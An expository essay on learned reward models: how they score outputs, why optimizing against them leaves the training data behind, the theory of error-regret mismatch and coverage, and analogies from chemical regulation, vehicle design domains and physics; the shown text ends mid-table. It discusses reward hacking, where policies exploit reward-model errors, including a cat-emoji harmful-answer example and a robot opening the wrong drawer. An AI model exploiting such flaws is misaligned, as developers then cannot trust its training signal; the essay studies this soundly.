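# Determining the domain of validity of learned reward and preference models

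## Learned reward models and how they are used

A reward model (or preference model) is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a numerical score estimating how people would judge it. Developers of large language models rely on reward models because much of what they want from a response (tact, clarity, usefulness to the person who asked) cannot be calculated with a formula or checked against an answer key, and because people cannot read everything a model writes during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a very small language model for only 100 steps, and even that run produced 25,600 responses to score. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the other responses.

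The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, divides it into three stages. First, the developer trains the language model to imitate good example responses. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The language model in this last stage is called the policy, and the copy from before the stage began is called the reference policy.

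### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, so the raw data is a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change. The person preferred the second, longer answer. The label records only which response was preferred, not whether the reason was the correct name, the warning or the length. A model fitted to such pairs has to infer the reason from the rest of the data.

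The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Fitting the model means choosing r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula makes the strong assumption that one number per response is enough. It implies that if people choose a over b 73% of the time, and b over c 73% of the time, they will choose a over c 88% of the time. Real annotators disagree with one another and attend to different things, so their choices may not fit this pattern.

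The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so the scores have no absolute zero. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, this arbitrary constant can differ between prompts. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another, and neither score shows that the response is good. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested reading raw scores as probabilities of being correct. For one widely used reward model, this gave an estimate of 0.90 when the true rate was 0.47.

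The usual design is a scalar reward model. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 of them in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the score is a weighted sum of those features. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine the weights only in directions that change score differences. For example, if no training pair contains one response with invented citations and one without, the data provides no information about how much invented citations should lower the score, and the weight is determined by pretraining and the fitting procedure.

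It helps to distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward is the quality the developer cares about, which nobody observes directly. The proxy reward is the learned model's score. The gold reward is a stand-in for the true reward in experiments, either a stronger model or an exact check, that the experimenter keeps out of training. Agnihotri and Kapoor, for instance, checked every response in their mathematics runs against the answer key but did not use the results in training, so that they could see where the proxy reward diverged from correctness.

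### Value models and generative judges

A value model, or critic, reads an unfinished response and forecasts the score to come:

V(prompt, first k tokens) = E[ r(prompt, whole response) | prompt, first k tokens ]

Some reinforcement learning algorithms forecast a response's final score from the tokens (word fragments) written so far, and use the forecast to work out which parts of the response contributed to its score. The forecast is an expectation over possible continuations, so the correct forecast changes when the policy generating them changes, even if the reward model stays fixed.

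Value models and scalar reward models can share an architecture, but they are not interchangeable. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model in the standard way, applying the loss only at each response's final token. Given two whole responses, the model scored the better one higher 90.3% of the time. It also returned scores for the first halves of the same responses, but its accuracy on these was 52.0%, close to chance. Half a response contains less information, but that explains only part of the drop. When Nikulkov added two loss terms that tie the intermediate outputs to the final score, accuracy on halves rose to 74.3%, while accuracy on whole responses stayed the same.

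A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its judgment, usually as a critique of two responses followed by a verdict. Training typically checks only the verdict, so a correct verdict receives full reward even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the hope that a model trained this way will also learn to reason correctly about its verdicts.

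Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, in which case it may need few or no human comparisons. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used in its Claude models, is an early, related method. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as having an AI rank pairs of outputs by human-written principles, then using those rankings to produce the preference score for reinforcement learning.

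Comparing seems to suit language-model judges better than grading, as it does people. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two such judges on descriptions of a simulated lander's flights, and both ordered the outcomes more accurately when they compared flights than when they scored each one alone. When scoring, the stronger judge gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, which left half of the relevant pairs tied.

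### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Developers' own reports come mostly from companies that release their models' weights, so these reports are a poor guide to current practice at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Among open-weight developers, the trend is clearly towards generative reward models.

DeepSeek went furthest by dropping scalar reward models altogether, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. Rules and test cases score the tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, a generative reward model grades responses using rubrics. That model is the policy itself, which DeepSeek trains to answer and judge at the same time. The approach reduces the need for human annotation, but the judge changes with every training step, so the result of a reliability test at one step may not hold at a later one.

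NVIDIA trained a separate judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The judge reasons about two responses, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a six-point scale. As its reason, NVIDIA cited earlier research in which generative models generalized better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduced reward hacking, the policy's exploitation of flaws in its reward. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA ran a judge of this type on every pair of responses sampled for a prompt. StepFun used less compute in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) by comparing each response with one fixed reference response. For research reports, it used a rubric judge with three ratings (satisfied, partly satisfied, unsatisfied). NVIDIA and StepFun also adjust the reward for length to keep responses from growing during training. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, Moonshot AI's judge for Kimi K3 writes a rubric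 and ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

Agnihotri and Kapoor still call scalar reward models the default. The developer Z.ai combines several kinds of reward signal in *GLM-5* (2026) and reports that rules are precise but cover few cases, trained outcome reward models are steady and efficient but easier to exploit, and generative reward models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

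### Two ways of optimizing against a score

A developer can use a score to change the policy, or leave the policy alone and use the score to choose among its outputs.

Changing the policy means reinforcement learning, commonly with a penalty for straying from the starting point. For each prompt the objective is

maximize E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to produce it than the reference policy was, then average over the policy's own responses. Identical policies give zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat.

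This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is π* itself: the reference policy, with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). (The arbitrary constant in the scores cancels against Z, so the missing zero does no harm here.)

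Because of the exponential, β has a large effect. At β = 1, one extra point multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and a response that was a million times rarer than another becomes equally likely if it scores 1.4 points higher. Actual training runs stop well short of the optimum. Agnihotri and Kapoor set β to 0.001 with rewards between 0 and 1, for which the formal optimum is roughly to always give the top-scoring response. A small learning rate and a stop after 100 steps kept their policy near its starting point. The amount of optimization therefore depends on how long training runs as well as on β.

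Choosing among outputs is simpler. In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence from the reference policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the distribution of u, the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores below a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-n sampling to its probability under the reference policy. The average logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that no two responses tie; with ties, the formula gives an upper limit.

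The KL divergence from the original policy is 0.19 nats with two draws, 1.8 with 16, and about 5.2 with 512. Once n is large, each further doubling adds a little under 0.7. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was originally, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

### Leaving the training data behind

Both methods lead to responses that the annotators rarely saw. Suppose that each training pair consists of two ordinary draws from the reference policy, and that there are 80,000 pairs, the size of the dataset Nikulkov used. The response selected by best-of-512 is, on average, at the 99.8th percentile of the reference policy's outputs as ranked by the reward model. Only about 300 of the 80,000 pairs would contain a response from the top 0.2%, and the expected number with two such responses is below one. Annotators would therefore almost never have compared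 the kind of responses that further optimization has to choose between. The reward model's ranking of these responses is extrapolated from comparisons involving lower-ranked ones. The extrapolation may be accurate, but the training data cannot show that it is.

Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update changes the distribution from which the next responses are sampled. The formula for π* also shows how the reward model's errors affect the policy. If r = R + e, where R is the true reward and e is the error, the weight on a response becomes exp(R/β) · exp(e/β), so overrating a response increases its weight by as much as an equal increase in true reward would. Errors may roughly cancel across ordinary responses, but they stop cancelling when responses are selected for high scores, because selection favours overrated ones. The same is true of best-of-n. Liu and colleagues give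 the danger of such exploitation as the reason for the KL penalty, but the penalty is the same for a given divergence from the reference policy whether it comes from real improvement or from exploiting the reward model's errors.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a policy whose gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as it trained against a purpose-trained generative judge with 4 billion parameters. At the same step, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge had a rating of 542. Such a decline is not inevitable, since the purpose-trained judge kept its advantage throughout when the judges answered without written reasoning. In a separate comparison, the judge with the best accuracy on a fixed test was not the best one to train against, so developers cannot tell from test accuracy alone how hard they can optimize a policy against a judge.

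A reward model's scores can also be unreliable when nothing is being optimized against them. A model trained on comparisons of chat replies may have to score contracts or computer code the day after release, and it will return a number for those too. Users therefore need to know for which inputs, and under how much optimization, they can trust the score.

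## What it means for a reward model to be valid in a region

A reward model's domain of validity is the set of inputs, conditions and amounts of optimization within which its error stays below a stated tolerance for a stated use. In symbols, a region D qualifies if

err(r, z) ≤ τ for every z in D

where r is the reward model, z is the object it scores or shapes, err is a measure of error and τ is the tolerance. A claim of validity is incomplete until someone has stated the object, the kind of error, the tolerance and the use.

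A claim that a reward model is valid can concern a single response, a pair of responses or a whole policy. A filter that blocks replies below some threshold relies on individual scores, a choice between two drafts relies on the scores of a pair, and reinforcement learning relies on the scores of everything the policy comes to write. Because comparisons don't give scores an absolute zero, setting a filter's threshold requires evidence beyond comparisons.

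Ranking error is the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Calibration error is the gap between the preference probabilities it implies and the choices people make. Regret is how much less true reward the developer's policy earns after optimization than the best available policy. These errors can change independently. For example, dividing every score by ten leaves the order of every pair unchanged, but a two-point lead that implied an 88% preference now implies 55%.

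A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be a poor training target. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce. The minimum time to gain a fixed amount of true reward scales as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model quickly may barely improve another.

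The developer has to state the tolerance as a number and say whether it applies to each object or to an average. A complete claim might read: "On English-language billing questions, when this model selects one of up to 16 replies drawn from policy P, the average true reward of its selections is within 0.2 points of what perfect scoring would achieve." If the developer replaces P or raises the number of replies to 500, the claim needs new evidence.

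### Good at ranking, bad as a target

A robotics experiment shows how differently one model can perform in two uses. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores video frames of a robot's attempt. On the untrained policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, which seems respectable.

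Most of those failures were attempts that got nowhere. In others, the robot opened the wrong drawer, and against these a success scored higher only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about a sixth of all failures, so they barely affected the overall figure. (The implied rate for the remaining failures is about 91%.)

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's completion check raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer.

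Optimization reweights outcomes by the exponential of their scores, so an outcome becomes more common if it outscores the outcomes it displaces. Opening the wrong drawer only had to outscore the attempts that got nowhere, which were the majority, and could do so even if it scored lower than success. Robometer was therefore adequate for sorting typical recordings into better and worse, but not as a training target. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the problem.

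The starting policy also matters. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy cube stood nearby. Luo and colleagues used the untrained policy's attempts to predict in which of three cube arrangements training would go wrong. Training with the same reward model raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

### What validity is not

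The training distribution describes which prompts and responses the annotators saw, and how often. The domain of validity can be wider than the training distribution, because a model that has learned the right features will score some unfamiliar responses correctly. It can also be narrower, because a type of response may appear in the data but be too rare, or too inconsistently labelled, for the model to learn.

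Generalization usually means performance on new examples from the same source as the training data, which a held-out test set measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, extends this idea to optimization. It defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference in the quality of preference predictions between the training distribution and the optimized policy's distribution. Validity depends on how good the predictions are in a region, so this gap is useful but cannot establish validity by itself. For example, a model that predicts 55% of preferences correctly under both distributions has no gap but is nearly useless.

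Robustness means that small or irrelevant changes to an input leave the score roughly the same. A reward model can be robust and still wrong. Suppose it has learned to score longer answers higher, a common shortcut that *From Approximation to Emergence* uses as an example. Its scores may hardly change when an answer is reworded or reformatted, but a policy trained against it will still pad its answers.

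### Low error, high regret

Average error is a poor guide to validity under optimization. Suppose a policy's ordinary answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the reward model scores them all correctly. One answer in a thousand is harmful and has a true reward of −5, but the model scores it 5, an overestimate of 10. The average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and the model misorders about one random pair in 500. A developer who checked a few hundred pairs would probably find one mistake or none.

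Best-of-n returns the harmful answer whenever it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n:

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning the harmful answer | Average true reward | Loss compared with perfect scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.55 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.11 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.69 | 5.69 |

With a tolerance of 0.5 points, this reward model is valid for best-of-n up to about n = 57. The model and its average error do not change at that point.

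A reward model can have low error on its data distribution, yet optimizing against it can produce a policy with high regret. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch and ask which data distributions rule it out.

One definition of a "safe" data distribution measures a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward over that distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. It scales regret from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. The distribution is safe for an error limit ε and a regret limit L if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L, so a single counterexample makes it unsafe.

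Their first theorem is positive. If the data distribution gives every possible action in every possible situation some probability, then a small enough ε makes it safe. As the average error approaches zero, no individual action can keep a large error, and the policy that is best under the learned reward becomes good under the true one. Fluri and colleagues also calculated how small ε has to be. It is sufficient that

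ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D · L

where R is the true reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, J is the total discounted reward that a policy earns, and min D is the probability of the rarest situation and action in the data. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof would gain little.

The min D factor can make the required ε extremely small. The factors before it multiply to at most 1/√2, so ε must be smaller than the probability of the rarest response. A 100-token response whose tokens each had a 50% chance has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If that were the rarest response to a single prompt, keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below about 6 × 10⁻³² of the reward range, which no amount of annotation could establish.

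In practice, a developer has a reward model with some fixed error. The second main result is that, for any fixed error ε, the data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its actions together have a probability below ε in the data. The proof changes the true reward only for that policy's actions, giving each of them the maximum score. Because those actions are so rare in the data, the change adds less than ε to the average error. The policy now earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal under the altered reward.

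Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model may have learned to penalize ordinary harmful answers, but the training data will contain almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The model can therefore overrate that style while barely increasing its training error. The same is true of many other styles. The stronger result is that every data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no actions. For ε = 0.01, a hundred such styles are enough, because no data distribution can give each of them more than 1% of its probability.

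### What regularization changes

A penalty for leaving the reference policy, such as the KL penalty, does not rule out the mismatch at a fixed error. If the error is small enough, the penalized policy is sure to beat the reference policy, provided that the reference policy was not already optimal for the penalized objective. But Fluri and colleagues show that a data distribution is still unsafe if it gives the actions of a worst-case policy a probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C depends on the form and strength of the penalty. The dangerous behaviour has to be rarer than it would without the penalty, but language models produce very many rare responses.

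They proved a version of the result for RLHF with Bradley-Terry comparisons, a KL penalty and training responses drawn from the reference policy. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, the data distribution is unsafe, whatever the mix of prompts.

The reason is again the exponential weighting. Suppose a bad response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and all the alternatives have equal scores. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy will give the bad response 99% of the time if it scores just 1.84 points higher than the alternatives. If that whole difference is error, it adds less than 0.000002 to the average error under the reference policy. For a response a thousand times rarer, the difference only has to be 0.69 points larger, and it adds even less to the average error.

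These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model consistent with the data exists, not that training would produce it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and describe their theorems as weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. That seems a fair reading. The theorems give no estimate of how often RLHF fails, but they rule out certifying a reward model by its average test error alone.

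They also found that optimization without a penalty is safe exactly when the data distribution satisfies a set of linear inequalities. The coefficients depend on the true reward, which is unknown whenever a reward model is needed, so this test is usable only in toy problems.

Stronger assumptions allow more positive, though still limited, results. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified case in which the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. Once the model has found that direction, the paper's bounds give a range of values for β that balance the gain from lowering β against the errors this amplifies. The range is narrower when an imperfect proxy determines which training examples receive most weight. In this setting, the domain of validity is limited by the strength of optimization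 as well as by the inputs.

### Coverage

The average error under the reference policy misleads because the optimized policy gives different weights to the same responses. Coverage coefficients measure how different those weights are. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref that produced the data, the average and uniform coefficients are

C(π) = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], with y drawn from π

C∞(π) = the largest value of π(y) / π_ref(y) over all y

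Both equal 1 when the policies are identical, and both grow as π concentrates on responses that were rare in the data. (A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage.) If e(y) is the reward model's error on a response, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average of |e| under π ≤ √( C(π) · average of e² under π_ref )

In the harmful-answer example, the average squared error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. A policy that always gives the harmful answer has a coefficient of 1,000, so the inequality limits its average error to √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which equals its actual error. For best-of-n, the density n·u^(n−1) gives C = n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. At n = 1,000, the limit is about 7.1 and the actual average error is 6.3. At n = 10, the limit is 0.73 and the actual average error is 0.1.

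Better algorithms cannot remove this dependence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that every method that selects responses by sampling from a reference policy and consulting a reward model will, in some case, fall short of a better policy by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), where C is the better policy's coverage coefficient and ε² is the reward model's average squared error. The worst-case loss of best-of-n also grows with √(n · ε²) as n increases. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer may have no way of knowing when increasing n starts to do harm, especially for an individual prompt.

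A coverage coefficient compares two distributions, so the same reward model, with the same data and test error, can be valid for one policy and invalid for another. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows that the coverage needed for a guarantee also depends on how the policy is optimized. A greedy method maximizes the learned reward and might settle on any of a large class of policies, so its guarantee depends on coverage of the whole class. A pessimistic method steers the policy towards covered outputs, so it needs good coverage only of the policy that the developer compares its result with.

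Coverage is a conservative measure because it ignores everything the model has learned about similarity. Replacing a common name in a good answer with a rare one may make the probability ratio jump while the score stays correct. Poor coverage therefore shows only that the data cannot guarantee that the score is correct, not that the score is wrong.

### How two industries write down a domain

Chemical regulators face a similar problem with models that predict a property such as toxicity from a substance's molecular structure. In 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, which list what should accompany such a model: a defined endpoint (the property the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain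 of applicability, measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The performance measures must show separately how well the model fits the data used to build it and how well it predicts new substances.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), written for officials who assess such models, describes the applicability domain as the range of chemical structures and responses in which a model predicts "with a given reliability". Developers can choose how to draw the boundary, but they must describe it in enough detail for an assessor to tell where a substance falls. They must also document known limitations, such as classes of chemical for which the model is unsuitable. Assessors normally set aside predictions for substances outside the domain unless there is a good reason to keep them, such as when no laboratory test is technically possible.

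Several details of the framework would suit reward models. The developer should measure performance inside the stated domain, and a narrower domain generally allows better performance. Approval for one regulatory purpose does not carry over to another. The framework also includes a warning that when a model looks for known toxic fragments, a prediction of "no effect" may mean only that the model has no information about the fragment in question. Similarly, a high safety score from a reward model may mean only that the model has not learned to recognize the harm in question.

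For automated vehicles, the corresponding term is the operational design domain, the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system to drive in. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes the manufacturer responsible for setting the domain's boundaries. The conditions include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area. The manufacturer must also file acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, evidence that the system meets them, and an operating manual that lists restrictions such as "no snow".

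These rules go beyond the chemical ones because they apply while the system is running. The vehicle must detect the conditions of its domain, anticipate leaving it, and respond at the boundary by stopping safely and warning any operator. A reward model has no built-in mechanism for doing any of this.

The concept has since spread. A 2026 European Commission amendment defines automated valet parking by its operational design domain, whereas the 2022 text referred to predefined parking facilities. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe the roads, weather, lighting and traffic for which they designed the system.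 The draft also required them to monitor vehicles in service and use what they learned to revise their list of hazards.

Neither practice accounts for optimization against the model. A policy in training shifts towards whatever its reward model overrates, whereas a substance's structure does not change in response to prediction errors, and snowfall does not depend on how well a car's cameras work. A developer stating a reward model's domain must therefore also specify the reference policy, the optimization method, and the largest n or KL divergence at which the error is known to stay within tolerance. This limit would be analogous to the scale at which a physical theory breaks down.

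## How physicists find where an effective theory stops working

Physicists routinely use theories they know are wrong outside some range. Such a theory, called an effective theory, leaves out details that do not matter within that range. For example, Galileo's rule that falling bodies gain speed at a constant rate ignores the fact that gravity weakens with height. Near the ground, gravity weakens by only about 0.03% per kilometre, so the rule works for a dropped stone, but it fails for a satellite.

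Here the fuller theory is known, so physicists can calculate the error at a given height. In harder cases they know only the general form of the missing terms. That can still be enough to estimate the breakdown scale, which is the value of some measured quantity, such as an angle or an energy, at which the omitted terms become as large as those the theory keeps.

### The pendulum

Schoolbooks give the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, as T0 = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the strength of gravity. The width of the swing does not appear. For an ideal pendulum released from rest at an angle a from the vertical, measured in radians, the full answer is

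T = T0 · (1 + a²/16 + 11a⁴/3072 + ...)

The schoolbook rule keeps only the 1. The first correction it drops is 0.25/16, or 1.6%, at 0.5 radians (29 degrees) and 15% at 90 degrees.

The usual quick estimate of a theory's error is the first term it omits. For the pendulum the exact period is known, so the estimate can be compared with the real error (all figures are percentages of T0):

| Release angle | First correction | Real error of the schoolbook rule | Second correction | Real error after adding the first correction |
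|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29° | 1.56 | 1.59 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 90° | 15.4 | 18.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 170° | 55 | 144 | 28 | 89 |

The first omitted term is an excellent estimate of the error for small pendulum swings, a tolerable one at 90 degrees and a useless one at 170. The estimate works when each term is much smaller than the one before, because the first omitted term is then larger than all the later ones combined. The domain of validity usually ends well short of the breakdown scale. The pendulum series stops converging at 180 degrees, where the pendulum balances upright and its period is infinite, but a clockmaker who can tolerate an error of 1% can use the small-angle formula only up to about 23 degrees.

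The series describes an ideal pendulum, so its terms contain no information about air resistance or a stretching string. Physicists can use an expansion to estimate only the errors that come from cutting it short.

### Fermi's theory of the weak force

In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described radioactive beta decay as four particles interacting at a single point. Physicists later found that the particles exchange a heavy particle, the W boson, whose mass M is about 80 GeV. (Particle physicists state masses as energies. A proton is a little under 1 GeV, and 1 GeV is 1,000 MeV.) If the exchange transfers momentum q, it contributes a factor of

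1/(M² + q²) = (1/M²) · (1 − q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ − ...)

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term. The ratio q²/M² is the expansion parameter, the small number whose powers order the terms. Power counting means estimating the rough size of each term from its power of q²/M², before calculating it in detail. Matching means setting the constants of the effective theory so that it agrees with the fuller theory at low energy. Here this gives G/√2 = g²/(8M²), where G is the strength of Fermi's point interaction and g is the strength of the W's coupling to other particles.

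A muon neutrino and an electron can collide to produce a muon and an electron neutrino. To leading order, Fermi's theory overstates the rate of this process by a factor of 1 + E²/M², where E is the total energy in the frame where the two momenta cancel and M is the mass of the W boson. The excess is 1% at 8 GeV, 10% at 25 GeV and 100% at 80 GeV.

Fermi's theory also becomes inconsistent by its own standards, though much later. Quantum mechanics requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to one, a condition called unitarity. For this collision, unitarity limits the cross-section (the effective target area, which determines the rate) to 2π/E². Fermi's theory gives G²E²/π. The limit falls with energy while the prediction rises, and they meet where

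E⁴ = 2π²/G²

With G = 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², this gives E ≈ 617 GeV, nearly eight times the mass of the W. At that energy the theory overstates the rate sixtyfold. A physicist who trusted the theory until it contradicted itself would have used it up to about 24 times the energy at which its error reached 10%. The lack of a contradiction is therefore weak evidence that a theory still works, although finding one does prove that something is missing.

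Measuring the interaction's strength at low energies would not have revealed the W's mass either. *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory Approach* (Contino, Falkowski and colleagues, 2016) points out that the muon's lifetime fixes only the ratio of the coupling g to the W's mass M. If g had been about 0.001, Fermi's theory could have failed just above the muon's mass of 0.1 GeV. If g had been about 4π, roughly the strongest coupling that makes sense, the W could have weighed 1,500 GeV. The same lifetime is compatible with breakdown scales that differ by a factor of more than 10,000. To narrow the range, physicists must assume something about the coupling or know something about the corrections.

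### Estimating the scale from the corrections

Quantum chromodynamics is a fuller theory of nuclear physics, but solving it directly is impractical for most nuclear problems, so many physicists use chiral effective field theory instead. In its usual form, protons and neutrons interact by exchanging pions, light particles with a mass of about 138 MeV, and through short-range "contact" terms whose strengths physicists fit to data. This form leaves out other, heavier particles.

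These calculations also need a cutoff, a setting that suppresses contributions from very high momentum so that the sums stay finite. *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) stresses that this cutoff is a tool for doing the calculation, whereas the breakdown scale depends on the lightest particles or states that the theory omits. Contino and colleagues, however, use "cut-off scale" to mean the breakdown scale.

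*Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory* (2015) adapted a statistical method for estimating the error that comes from stopping such an expansion early. Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2017), in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, extended it to more kinds of measurement. They write a predicted quantity X as

X = X_ref · (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + ...), with Q ≈ max(p, m_π)/Λ

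where X_ref sets the overall size, p is the momentum of the colliding particles, m_π is the pion's mass and Λ is the breakdown scale. The truncation error is the sum of all the terms beyond the last one calculated. Nobody knows their coefficients, so the method treats every coefficient as a random draw from one distribution, centred on zero and with an unknown typical size. The calculated coefficients provide evidence about that size, which in turn gives a probability distribution for the error. For example, if the typical size is 1, Q is 1/3 and the calculation stops at Q³, the first omitted term contributes a typical error of 1.2%. Including all the later terms raises it only to 1.3%.

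Physicists can use the same assumption to estimate Λ. If they set Λ too large, Q is too small and the coefficients have to grow from order to order to compensate, while if they set it too small, the coefficients shrink. The most probable values of Λ keep the coefficients about the same size across orders.

The corrections to a pendulum's period can be written in powers of (a/A)², where a is the amplitude of the swing and A is a trial breakdown angle. With A = 2 radians, the first three coefficients are 0.25, 0.057 and 0.015, and with A = 8 they are 4, 15 and 62. With A = 4 they are 1, 0.92 and 0.96. Coefficients this close to 1 suggest a breakdown at 4 radians, but that is 229 degrees, 27% above the true limit of 180. Three coefficients near 1 therefore locate the limit only approximately.

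Melendez and colleagues estimated a breakdown scale of about 600 MeV from both the total rate of neutron-proton collisions and the rate's variation with angle. Measurements that depend on the particles' spins gave a higher estimate.

### Checking the estimate

A 68% error interval should contain the right answer about 68% of the time. Melendez and colleagues tested this by calculating the intervals at one order and counting how often they contained the result at the next. With Λ = 600 MeV, the success rates for the total collision rate at 17 energies matched the stated probabilities, within the expected scatter. The intervals also performed well on average against the Nijmegen analysis, a standard summary of measured scattering data, but this second check is not fully independent because the nuclear force had been fitted to the same analysis.

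Neighbouring energies and angles give similar results, so counting each as a separate test overstates the evidence. In *Assessing Correlated Truncation Errors in Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials*, Millican, Furnstahl and colleagues (2024) therefore treated each coefficient as a smooth random curve (a Gaussian process). They estimated the curves' typical size and smoothness at some energies and angles, then tested the result at others. The model generally worked, but the curves varied faster with angle at high momentum than at low momentum, although the model assumes uniform smoothness. The held-out points were calculations, so passing the test shows that the corrections behave regularly, while agreement with nature has to be checked separately against experiments.

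Order-by-order checks can catch a problem that a comparison with experiment would miss. In some versions of the nuclear force, the cutoff smooths over distances so large that it removes part of the pions' effect, and the contact terms have to compensate. The corrections then alternate between large and small. Melendez and colleagues found that the error intervals for these versions were too wide at one order and too narrow at the next, and noted that the two faults could cancel on average in a comparison with data.

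Millican, Furnstahl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Convergence Patterns Across Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials*, repeated the exercise on several versions of the force, allowing for the change in smoothness. If 600 MeV is a property of the theory, the estimate should settle down as they include more orders, and different versions should agree. Three of their results, in MeV, were:

| Version of the nuclear force | Terms up to Q³ | Up to Q⁴ | Up to Q⁵ |
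|---|---|---|---|
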